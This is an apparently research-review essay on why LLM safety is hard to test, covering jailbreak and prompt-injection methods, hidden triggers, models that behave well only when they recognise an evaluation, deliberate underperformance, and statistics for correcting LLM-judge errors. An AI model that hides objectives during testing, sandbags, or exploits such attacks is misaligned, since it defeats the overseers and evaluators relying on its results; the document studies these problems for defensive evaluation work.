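Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier problems with classifiers. Every part of the standard image problem is defined exactly. An attacker takes a picture of a cat, changes each colour value by at most 8 steps, and succeeds if the label changes.

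With a language model, the trouble starts with the word "harmful", which has no formal definition. Most researchers now let another language model decide, which Rando and colleagues consider circular. People without specialist knowledge do not always do better, since they may be unable to tell whether bomb-making instructions would actually work. Schwinn and colleagues put the same difficulty in mathematical terms. For an input x, they define a model's weakness as

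δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)) over all allowed changes x′ of x,

where f is the model and d measures the distance between two outputs. For a classifier, d is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. There is no comparable measure for text. "Your refund is approved" and "Your refund is not approved" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while "We'll pay you back" shares almost no words with the first and means much the same. A language model also gives a distribution over replies, so a full comparison would involve two distributions.

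Whether a classifier's answer is right depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the label should change, and nobody would call this an attack. To define the problem, researchers had to choose a set of changes that leave the right answer the same, and a small region around the image was a convenient choice. A ban on harmful output applies whatever the input is. At the shop, the router should send a message elsewhere if a customer rewrites a billing question as a complaint about a broken kettle, but the reply generator should not promise a forbidden refund in answer to either version. There is no reason to limit the attacker to small edits, so the region becomes the set of all possible messages, and neither verification nor smoothing can cover it. Some attackers can even retrain the model or delete parts of it. Allowing this would make no sense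 in the image problem, because anyone who could retrain a classifier could simply make it inaccurate.

Finding bad inputs is also harder for language models. Automated attacks reliably beat undefended image classifiers by calculating how a tiny change to each pixel affects the error and following the steepest direction. Words do not vary continuously, and no formula expresses harm, so automated attacks on language models optimise substitutes for it, such as the probability that a reply opens with agreement. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than programs do. Testers therefore lose a check they have with images, where a defence that survives an attacker with no limits must have a faulty evaluation, because the attacker could swap in a different picture. Schwinn and colleagues point out that a language model that survives an unlimited automated attack may just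 have faced a poor search.

Successful attacks may be getting easier to find. An attack by Chen and colleagues, which had full access to the model and its defences, got past a defended Llama-3-8B on 99.3 percent of 50 prompts. They counted any reply without refusal phrases as a success, so some of those replies may have been harmless. The same attack left more than 60 percent of prompts apparently safe against defences that alter the prompt at random, and the researchers attribute much of that to the randomness interfering with the search. Low success rates against such defences are therefore poor evidence of safety.

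Measurement is the remaining difficulty. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool other judges. If a developer filters a model's replies with a program similar to the judge, the model can get a near-perfect score while failing wherever the judge does. A model that refuses everything also looks perfectly safe, so testers have to measure usefulness too, and no single accuracy figure does that for a general-purpose assistant. Companies update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Statistical methods can correct for a judge's errors if the error rate is known, but they can't determine what counts as harm.

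### Which difficulties come from the outputs

Rando and colleagues compare classifiers that face small changes to their inputs with generators that face unrestricted ones, so the cases differ in both the inputs allowed and the outputs possible. The shop can illustrate the two missing combinations. Its router accepts any message but has only ten labels, while a reply generator behind a menu could write free text but answer only, say, 500 fixed questions.

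| Difficulty | Ten labels, any message | Free text, 500 fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Defining failure | Mostly easy, except for ambiguous messages | Hard for "harmful", easy for a banned phrase |
| Limiting the attacker | No natural limit | The menu sets the limit |
| Searching for the worst input | Still a search through text, with a clearer target | Testers can try every question |
| Measuring failure | Compare two labels | Needs a judge |

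Free-text outputs make failure harder to define and measure, while unrestricted inputs leave the attacker without a limit. Searching for failures depends on both inputs and outputs. If users could only choose questions from a fixed menu, the tester would still have to sample each question many times when the generator's replies vary, but no one could use a wording the tester hadn't seen.

A result in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) supports this division. If a verifier can only query a model, establishing that a yes-or-no property holds for every input up to a given length takes, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. For 32-token messages, that is 10^160 queries, whether the model returns an essay or a single bit. Avoiding this requires restricting the inputs to a set whose structure a proof can exploit, such as those that follow a fixed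 grammar.

The same limit appears with small outputs in Maloyan's (2026) thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. For a model that makes a discrete decision, Maloyan proves that vulnerability to an attack that makes localised changes is at most 1 − R, where R is the expected probability that the decision survives a small change to the input. For other attacks, Maloyan offers only a model fitted to data, although the decision is still discrete.

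A proof is sometimes possible even when outputs are large. One set of problems in the verification competition concerns networks that generate pictures of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. The generator's output space is enormous, but its input is only five numbers, which the problems confine to small ranges, and the second network provides a fixed test of the output. However, the proof concerns the estimated distance, and that estimate may not match what the picture shows.

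Rando and colleagues also discuss a case that separates the two causes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model take an unauthorised action, such as sending an email. There is little dispute about whether the attack succeeded, because the model either sent the email or didn't. Defending against the attack remains hard because the instructions can take any form and appear anywhere in the material.

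Their distinction between properties that depend on the input and properties that don't is sound, but it isn't the same as the distinction between classifiers and generators. The shop could require that the router never send anything to a queue that pays refunds automatically. That rule is the same for every message, even though the router is a classifier with only ten labels. Some safety rules for free text do depend on the input. For example, a reply that gives a customer's home address is fine if that customer asked for it and a failure if somebody else did. Even for classifiers, the small region was chosen partly for convenience. A spammer can rewrite a message completely, and Schwinn and colleagues cite image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes but failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed.

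The view also risks exaggerating what classifier researchers had, which was a precise question and a partial answer to it. Rando and colleagues themselves say that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps. The most robust gets 75 percent of images right under a standard set of attacks and 94 percent without an attack, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent without one. The 75 percent only means that those attacks failed. Proofs for changes of that size reach about 35 percent on the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

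### Could a rule for every input be easier to enforce?

Some researchers conclude the opposite because a ban on harmful output applies to every input. A classifier must label guacamole as guacamole but never give a cat that label, so the correct output depends on the input, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers, even though a judge would pass each one.

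The objection has more force when the rule is exact. If the shop's software blocks every reply that contains the words "guaranteed refund", then no input can get those words to a customer. This guarantee holds for all 10^160 replies, and nobody has to test the model to obtain it. No equivalent filter could catch the router's mistakes, because the label "billing" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Schwinn and colleagues make a related point when they list arguments against their own position. They say that meaningful outputs give a defender something to inspect, and that programs that screen the inputs and outputs of language models have done well in experiments. But the shop's filter would let through "we promise to return your money", so it doesn't guarantee what the shop wanted, which is that the model never promises a refund.

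Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, aim for something between a banned phrase and a general ban on harm. For models with a narrow job, such as customer support, they provide a certificate that bounds the probability of output outside that domain, even when an attacker chooses the prompt. This counts against the claim that free text rules out guarantees against attackers. For the shop, such a certificate could limit the chance that the reply generator writes malware. It would do little to limit forbidden refund promises, which are within the domain of customer support.

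Rando and colleagues answer two further objections. The first is that layers of filters and monitoring may reduce failures enough, even if no part of the system is provably safe. They accept that such systems protect users but object that outsiders can't test them rigorously when the details are secret. The second is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They reply that this may be progress on average cases, while most models still produce harmful text under a determined attack. That reply is fair if the claim concerns attackers. But if the shop claims only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages leads to a forbidden promise, progress on average cases is what it needs, and the binomial bound can measure that progress.

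### The proposal for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrower questions to regain some of the precision of the image problem. Testers would examine one kind of failure at a time, such as the use of slurs after an explicit instruction, because detecting a slur is much easier than judging harm in general. Existing benchmarks often merge different concerns into one score. Some include copyright violations, although certain developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. A low score may therefore reflect a design choice and not measure resistance to attack.

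To study search separately from harm, Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, and anyone could check whether an attack had extracted the key. If an attack failed, they would know that the search was at fault, which ordinary tests of language models can't show. Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to use fixed, open models, shared code and public leaderboards so that others can repeat the results. Rando and colleagues also recommend formal sub-problems for scientific work, but they see value in demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems when the danger is clear and immediate.

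The proposal supplies a clear rule for marking outputs, which the pass/fail view also requires, but it doesn't make the output space smaller. It also leaves the attacker's input unrestricted, so passing tests against known attacks still doesn't prove that no attack exists.

The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that success on small problems may not carry over to real use. Researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, was enough to get past most leading models of the time. Automated attacks had missed both tricks, which people discovered by studying the full problem. The simplified tests also leave out the filters and monitoring that real attackers face. Schwinn and colleagues therefore offer their approach as a complement to broader testing. A developer who adopts it could make a well-supported claim about slurs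 under a named set of attacks, but would need separate evidence for any claim about harm in general.

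## The view that behavioural tests cannot establish the strongest safety claims for any system

A precise rule for marking outputs doesn't help if the system behaves differently once testing is over. Suppose the shop's reply generator has learned to talk customers out of refunds they are owed, but only when a message doesn't look like a test. It would pass 2,995 tests, or 3 million, just as a generator without the habit would. Seth and Sankarapu, researchers at Lexsi Labs, base their position on this problem. Test results can't show that a property is absent, because a model that hides it during testing gets the same results as a model that never had it.

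*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this view formally. If each possible test record is as likely from one model as from another, no analysis of the record can tell the two models apart. Passing the tests shows only that a model behaves well under those tests, and some models that pass may behave badly elsewhere.

The tests are still useful. Suppose that before testing, a developer is 90 percent sure that a model has no hidden objective, and assigns a 5 percent chance to one that the tests would reveal and a 5 percent chance to one that the model would conceal during testing. A clean result rules out the objective that the tests would reveal, so the chance of any hidden objective falls from 10 percent to 5/95, or about 5.3 percent. But the chance of a concealed one rises slightly, from 5 to 5.3 percent, and more tests of the same kind can't lower it.

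Santos-Grueiro also built such a model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using ordinary training on harmless material. It complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not how often training produces one by accident. A model that has merely overfitted to the style of test prompts produces the same test results without being deceptive.

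### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from the results. A fragile claim may still be true. The shop's claim about 2,995 clean tests would be fragile if no outsider could rerun them, and giving outsiders access would fix that. A claim that the model has no hidden objective would remain fragile even with that access, because the tests are the wrong kind of evidence for it.

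They accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

One success proves that a capability is present, but proving that it is absent is harder because a model may underperform on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu say elsewhere that tests can't verify limits on catastrophic capability. The first row looks too generous, because a model that can recognise tests could hide bias just as it could hide an objective.

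They worry that governments now ask for the harder sort of claim. They examined 21 governance documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and compared the access each document's evidence assumes with the access outside evaluators usually get. None of the documents matched on every claim. Singapore's AI Verify programme came closest because it is mostly limited to things that tests can measure. They acknowledge that the grading is partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text.

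### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to behavioural tests:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, and predicts whether they carry a concept such as deception.
- Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with numbers from a different input. If the behaviour changes, that part of the model helps to cause it.
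- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant structure appeared during safety training.

In the proposed pilot, the developer's model stays sealed inside secure hardware while an independent evaluator repeats each analysis. The evaluator must set the pass thresholds in advance and publish the outcome even if the analysis fails.

In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. That accuracy is impressive, but it would not certify that deception is absent. If 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would flag nearly all of them along with about 10,000 honest replies. Researchers also need known examples of deception to train the probe, and an unknown objective may look different from those examples inside the model.

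Seth and Sankarapu concede that the study of model internals isn't mature enough to establish on its own what behavioural tests cannot. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A developer could also train a model to produce good probe readings even if the probed structure did nothing to make the model safe. Probes and small-scale patching are practical for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching of models above 405 billion parameters is not yet feasible in secure hardware. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it may replace one fragile assurance with another. They hope that agreement between three methods will reduce this risk, and if the pilot fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

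The pilot is also limited to claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help with bioweapons, and the evaluator must be able to tell in each case whether it did. The claim that a model has no hidden objective doesn't fit this form. The pilot would therefore mostly strengthen claims that tests can already partly support.

### Building safety around the model

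Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that testing is not enough, but they propose safeguards outside the model. They think engineers must know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties required of it. Nobody knows this about a large neural network, so they would treat it as an untrusted component and have something else check it. Their goal is to make the use of AI safe, rather than the AI itself. For example, the shop's payment software could refuse any refund above 50 euros, and that limit would hold even if the agent had a hidden objective.

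Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models intractable. They argue that training suppresses harmful outputs only imperfectly because a language model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. They also admit that correctness is hard to specify or check when a system relies mostly on a general-purpose model, and that the checker will then often be another AI. As with the filter for banned phrases, software can exactly enforce a limit on refunds, but not a rule against misleading customers.

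In reply to a similar proposal, Seth and Sankarapu argue that outside controls limit the risk only while the controls hold, whereas laws often concern the model itself. The two pairs largely defend different claims. The refund limit supports the claim that the shop never pays out more than 50 euros at once, but it provides no evidence about the model's objectives.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, make a related criticism of frontier AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Frontier AI developers borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation but, the researchers say, left out much of what made it work. AI safety cases tend to argue that a model is safe to release because its developer couldn't find anything wrong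 with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety.

Feakins and colleagues would start from a list of hazards and record what the developer did about each one, from choosing training data to monitoring after release. Their worked example covers help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Much of the evidence in it is a placeholder, such as an "X%" reduction in risk, so the example only illustrates how such an argument would be structured. Test results would have to fill several of the gaps. The comparison with aircraft is also limited because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, physics bounds the conditions an aircraft can meet and engineers know comparatively well how aircraft fail,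 neither of which is true of frontier AI.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), also from York, doubt that anyone who can't see how a model works can make a strong case that it is incapable of harm. They note that conventional safety targets may be one failure in a million operations or fewer, while jailbreaks succeed in tens of percent of tests. Whether that gap is unacceptable depends on how people use the model, and developers' safety frameworks mostly leave use out.

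### Whether the outputs matter

The identical-record argument applies equally to the router. Suppose it sends every message containing one odd phrase to a queue that pays refunds automatically. If the phrase is rare, random tests will almost certainly miss this behaviour.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general limit. Let ε be the probability that a test input sets off the trigger and δ the probability that an input in real use does. Let L be the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the risk in use from m random tests, there is a model for which the average error is at least

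(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If the trigger occurs in 1 test input in a million but in half of real inputs, and L is 1, the formula gives about 12 percentage points after 2,995 tests. It contains no term for the number of possible outputs. The trigger can also be innocent, as in one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly on dry roads and a customer drives only in snow.

A tester who can choose the inputs may do better than one who samples at random. But Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical search can find some triggers, although anyone with the key can set them off. A system can have such a trigger even if it doesn't produce free text.

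A small classifier does have one advantage, because formal verification can rule out every trigger inside a limited region of inputs.

### When the statistical bound still holds

The binomial bound requires test inputs to resemble inputs in use, and a system that recognises tests breaks this requirement. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes an audit that meets it. Before the audit period begins, the auditor randomly selects which real cases to examine and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the selection without revealing it. The system handles all the cases as usual. An independent party then judges the selected ones, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can confirm it hasn't changed.

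The system receives no information about which cases are in the sample, so it can't behave better on those cases alone. Its failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of its failure rate in use, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on that rate holds whether or not the system has a hidden objective.

Separate tests give no such protection. Suppose a system fails with probability p in use, recognises a fraction r of tests, and reduces its failure probability by a fraction s on those it recognises. Its failure probability in testing is then

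p(1 − rs).

In deVadoss's example, a regulator allows a 5 percent failure rate, and a system passes if it fails at most 11 of 400 cases. The system's true failure rate is 6 percent, and the sealed audit wrongly passes it 0.2 percent of the time. Suppose the system fails 60 percent less often when it recognises a test. Separate tests then wrongly pass it 8.7 percent of the time if it recognises half of them, and 74.3 percent of the time if it recognises all of them. These figures come from calculations, not from tests of a real model.

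The sealed audit's serious drawback for safety is that it examines live cases, so it can't inform the decision to release a model, and any failure it finds has already happened. A shop can probably tolerate a few bad replies, but nobody would want to measure the rate of catastrophes this way. The result also covers only the audited period, and a trigger that first appears later would not be in the sample. The audit establishes a failure rate and does not refute Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives.

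### Whether models recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations and which came from real users. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. *EvalDetectBench* measures what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they do unprompted, and its public records may not match any company's real traffic.

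Signs that models recognise tests also appear in their internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

A model's text is becoming a less reliable sign of whether it has recognised a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Free text still gives testers an occasional clue that a bare label can't. If the shop restricted a large model to ten queue names, testers would lose that clue, but the model might recognise tests as well as before.

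Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that behaviour changed little when reasoning models said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

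The bound depends heavily on how much a system changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. If deVadoss's system recognised 80 percent of tests but cut its failures by only 5 percent on those, separate tests would wrongly pass it less than 1 percent of the time. With a 60 percent cut, they would wrongly pass it about 40 percent of the time. Some evaluators already withhold a verdict because of this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes one that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

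### What would settle the dispute

Experiments can show whether real models hide well enough for the identical-record argument to matter, but they cannot refute it, because it is true by definition of any model that hides perfectly. deVadoss proposes running the sealed audit on a real software agent whose work a program can check, then repeating it while giving the agent clues about which cases are in the sample. If the failure rates were the same, recognition of sampled cases would not be distorting the results for that agent on those tasks.

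Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. They would also revise it if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Either finding would require experiments on models whose objectives the researchers already know. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such experiment, in which teams searched a model for an objective that others had planted. Teams with interpretability tools did markedly better than a team without access to the model's data.

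They add that they would reconsider if oversight bodies accepted documented procedures as sufficient proof that catastrophic risks are absent. That is a weaker reason to reconsider, since an oversight body can accept evidence that doesn't support the claim.

A similar experiment could test the role of output size directly. Researchers could plant the same trigger in two copies of one model, restrict one copy to ten labels, let the other write freely, and give both to auditors who don't know the trigger. If the auditors found the trigger more often in the copy that writes freely, a larger output space would help the tester.

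## Can a judge replace the correct label?

The coin model assumes that somebody marks every output correctly. For routers, an employee can list the correct queue for each message once, and software can score every router the shop builds against that list. A verdict on a free-text reply applies only to that wording. When the shop updates its generator, the new version words nearly every reply differently, so somebody has to read them all again. Developers often give this work to a language model, which makes mistakes.

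The employee makes mistakes too, and the arithmetic below applies equally to a router scored against a faulty list. But the shop can justify checking a list carefully if it will use the list for years.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the count

Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a reply that really fails. Its specificity, t, is the probability that it passes a reply that is really fine. (Some researchers count a correct answer as the positive case, which swaps the two names. Here sensitivity always concerns failures.) If p is the true failure probability, the judge flags a share of replies equal to

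q = s p + (1 − t)(1 − p).

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Rogan and Gladen devised this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies equally often.

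Suppose the generator breaks shop policy in 0.1 percent of its replies, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. Among 10,000 replies there are about 10 failures, and the judge catches 9. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 good replies, so only about 1 in 12 flagged replies is a real failure.

The false alarms also spoil the upper confidence bound:

| What the tester uses | Upper bound, 95 percent confidence |
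|---|---|
| A perfect judge, which finds 10 failures | 0.17 percent |
| The imperfect judge's 109 flags, taken at face value | 1.28 percent |
| The same flags, corrected, with s and t known exactly | 0.31 percent |
| The same, with t estimated from 1,000 good replies | about 0.7 percent |

The face-value figure is still a valid upper bound, because this judge flags more replies than actually fail whenever the true failure rate is below about 9 percent. But it is far too high to support the shop's claim. The correction removes the false alarms on average, but not the random variation in their number, which is as large as the quantity the shop wants to measure. If the real false-alarm rate were 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the corrected estimate would double to 0.21 percent, and at 1.1 percent it would be slightly negative. People would have to label about 38,000 good replies to estimate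 the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

Missed failures are more dangerous because they make the bound too low. A judge with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 20 percent might pass all 2,995 replies in a test. The uncorrected formula would then give a bound of 0.1 percent, but the results support only a bound of 0.5 percent.

### How often real judges err

In some safety evaluations, most of the judge's errors are false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store memories between tasks, a person checked 1,710 verdicts from a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The judge caught 95 to 100 percent of violations, but only 50 to 69 percent of its flags were correct. On replies that drew on memory, it raised 112 false alarms and missed 2 violations, so the researchers present their violation rates as upper bounds.

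*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-alarm rates from 3 to 90 percent. GPT-5.4's rate was 26 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 9 percent. If 0.1 percent of conversations were harmful, even a judge with a 3 percent rate would raise about 30 false alarms for every harmful conversation.

Judges do worse when an attacker has shaped the text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one safety judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, while guessing would score about 0.5. Accuracy also depended on the category of harm, so an evaluation may mostly measure the harms that judges easily recognise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated harms.

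Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 items that one judge had confidently got wrong. A jury of three language models, using the median of their verdicts, gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

### When a judge is worth using

The corrected estimate has three sources of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine them in a formula for its variance, which in terms of failures reads

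[q(1 − q)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²,

where n is the number of replies the judge marked, m₁ the number of failures that people labelled and m₀ the number of good replies that people labelled. Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, p² is tiny and the third term, which comes from the false alarms, dominates.

They tested the resulting interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracy rates. Each simulation used 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. An interval computed from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

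If people have to label replies anyway, the shop could skip the judge and estimate the failure rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge still helps, assuming that it can mark unlimited replies for free. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity a, and many human labels, the true failure rate must lie within

½ ± √(½ − 1/(4(2a − 1)²)).

A judge that is right 90 percent of the time helps only if between 17 and 83 percent of replies fail. At 99 percent accuracy, the range widens to between 1 and 99 percent. To help at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the judge has to be right 99.9 percent of the time. As a rough rule, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the failure rate it measures.

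Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels alone.

### Moving the pass mark

Testers who want a decision and not an estimate can build the judge's errors into the pass mark. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the assumption that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit α, and certify the model only if the evidence against this is strong enough. People label a small set of outputs, which the judge also marks, to estimate s and t. The judge alone then marks a much larger set. A limit of α on failures corresponds to a limit on flags of

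α′ = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) α.

The test subtracts a safety margin from α′ and certifies the model if the flagged share is below the result. The margin covers the same three sources of uncertainty as Lee and colleagues' formula. It is larger when there are few human labels, which makes the test harder to pass.

Feng and colleagues simulated the test with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge verdicts and a failure limit of 25 percent. They also applied it to two-label classifiers for toxic comments and hate speech, and to free-text replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They report that the test kept the chance of certifying a bad model to about 5 percent in every setting. Compared with using human labels alone, adding an accurate judge made the test more likely to certify a good model, and adding a poor judge made it less likely. The same formulas worked for two-label outputs and free text,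 which supports the view that the size of the output space doesn't matter once testers have measured the judge's errors.

In one published example, the test certified a hate-speech classifier that was wrong 41 percent of the time, although the limit was 30 percent. The judge happened to raise many false alarms in a sample of 25 labelled tweets, so the test estimated its false-alarm rate at 53 percent and raised the limit on flags to 67 percent. The judge flagged 45 percent of the larger set, which was below that limit, so the classifier passed. Overestimating a judge's false-alarm rate can therefore cause the test to certify an unsafe model, although the safety margin is meant to keep such cases rare.

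At the shop, where failures are much rarer, the test has the opposite problem. Suppose the shop wants to certify a failure rate below 0.2 percent and has 1,000 human-labelled replies. The judge caught the one failure among them but also flagged 10 good replies. The limit on flags is then about 1.2 percent, and the margin lowers the pass mark to about 0.65 percent. Even a generator that never failed would have about 1 percent of its replies flagged, so it would almost never pass. The judge also fails to meet Feng and colleagues' condition for beating human labels. With 90 percent sensitivity and a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.045 percent, and it is 1 percent.

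The guarantee is also weakest in this case. Feng and colleagues describe it as holding for finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, including the number of labelled failures. With one labelled failure, that error could be large. They acknowledge that their approximation is less reliable when failures are rare and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead, which would be valid but very wide. If the shop splits its 5 percent chance of error equally among q, s and t, and the judge catches the one labelled failure, the shop can conclude only that the judge's sensitivity is above 1.7 percent.

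*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the failure rate when there are few human labels. The method estimates the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, choosing the values that make all the verdicts most probable while keeping both judge rates within ranges computed from the human labels. Each range is a 75 percent credible interval, meaning it should contain the true value with probability 75 percent. These limits stop a small sample from producing wild estimates. On toxic comments and on Alpaca-7B's replies, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with the best alternatives. Making separate estimates for cases where the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30 percent.

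In exchange, the method introduces some bias. If the assumed judge rates are wrong, more data does not remove the bias, so the method suits small samples better than large ones. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the result 999 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Shen and colleagues proved their results only for fixed judge rates, but in practice they use ranges. A lower average error helps when comparing models, but an assurance claim requires an upper bound.

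### A correction that reversed the answer

All these methods assume that the judge makes the same errors on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when this assumption fails, correction can make a comparison less accurate. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better according to the answer key, but 12.7 points worse according to the raw verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large. After a correction that used one set of labelled answers for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points worse, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points worse.

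The correction divides the raw difference by Youden's J. On Qwen's answers J was 0.38, so the raw difference of 12.7 becomes about 33. On Gemma's answers J was only 0.09, which means the judge's verdicts barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, and it accepted Gemma's wrong answers especially often. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored the better model lower, by 22 points after correction.

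Labelling a separate set of answers for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from 64 points worse to 53 points better. Another method, starting from the human labels and using the judge only to refine them, gave the right direction but overstated the difference at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between them. That check would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the differences in J could have been due to chance and the shared correction still showed a clear gap between two models that were almost tied.

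The shop would run the same risk if it measured its judge's accuracy on the old generator's replies and used the result to assess a new generator. It could mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for a change in safety. In Fiedler's study, the problem occurred despite a short list of possible answers, though the answer key made it visible.

### Failures that nobody has labelled

To show with 95 percent confidence that its judge catches at least 90 percent of failures, the shop needs 29 labelled failures, and the judge must catch all of them. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a person would have to read about 29,000 random replies to find that many. Collecting failures from customer complaints, or having staff provoke or write them, takes much less work. Lee and colleagues' correction still works with such a set, because the proportion of failures in it can differ from that in the test set.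 However, the judge must flag the same share of failures in both sets, and the same share of good replies.

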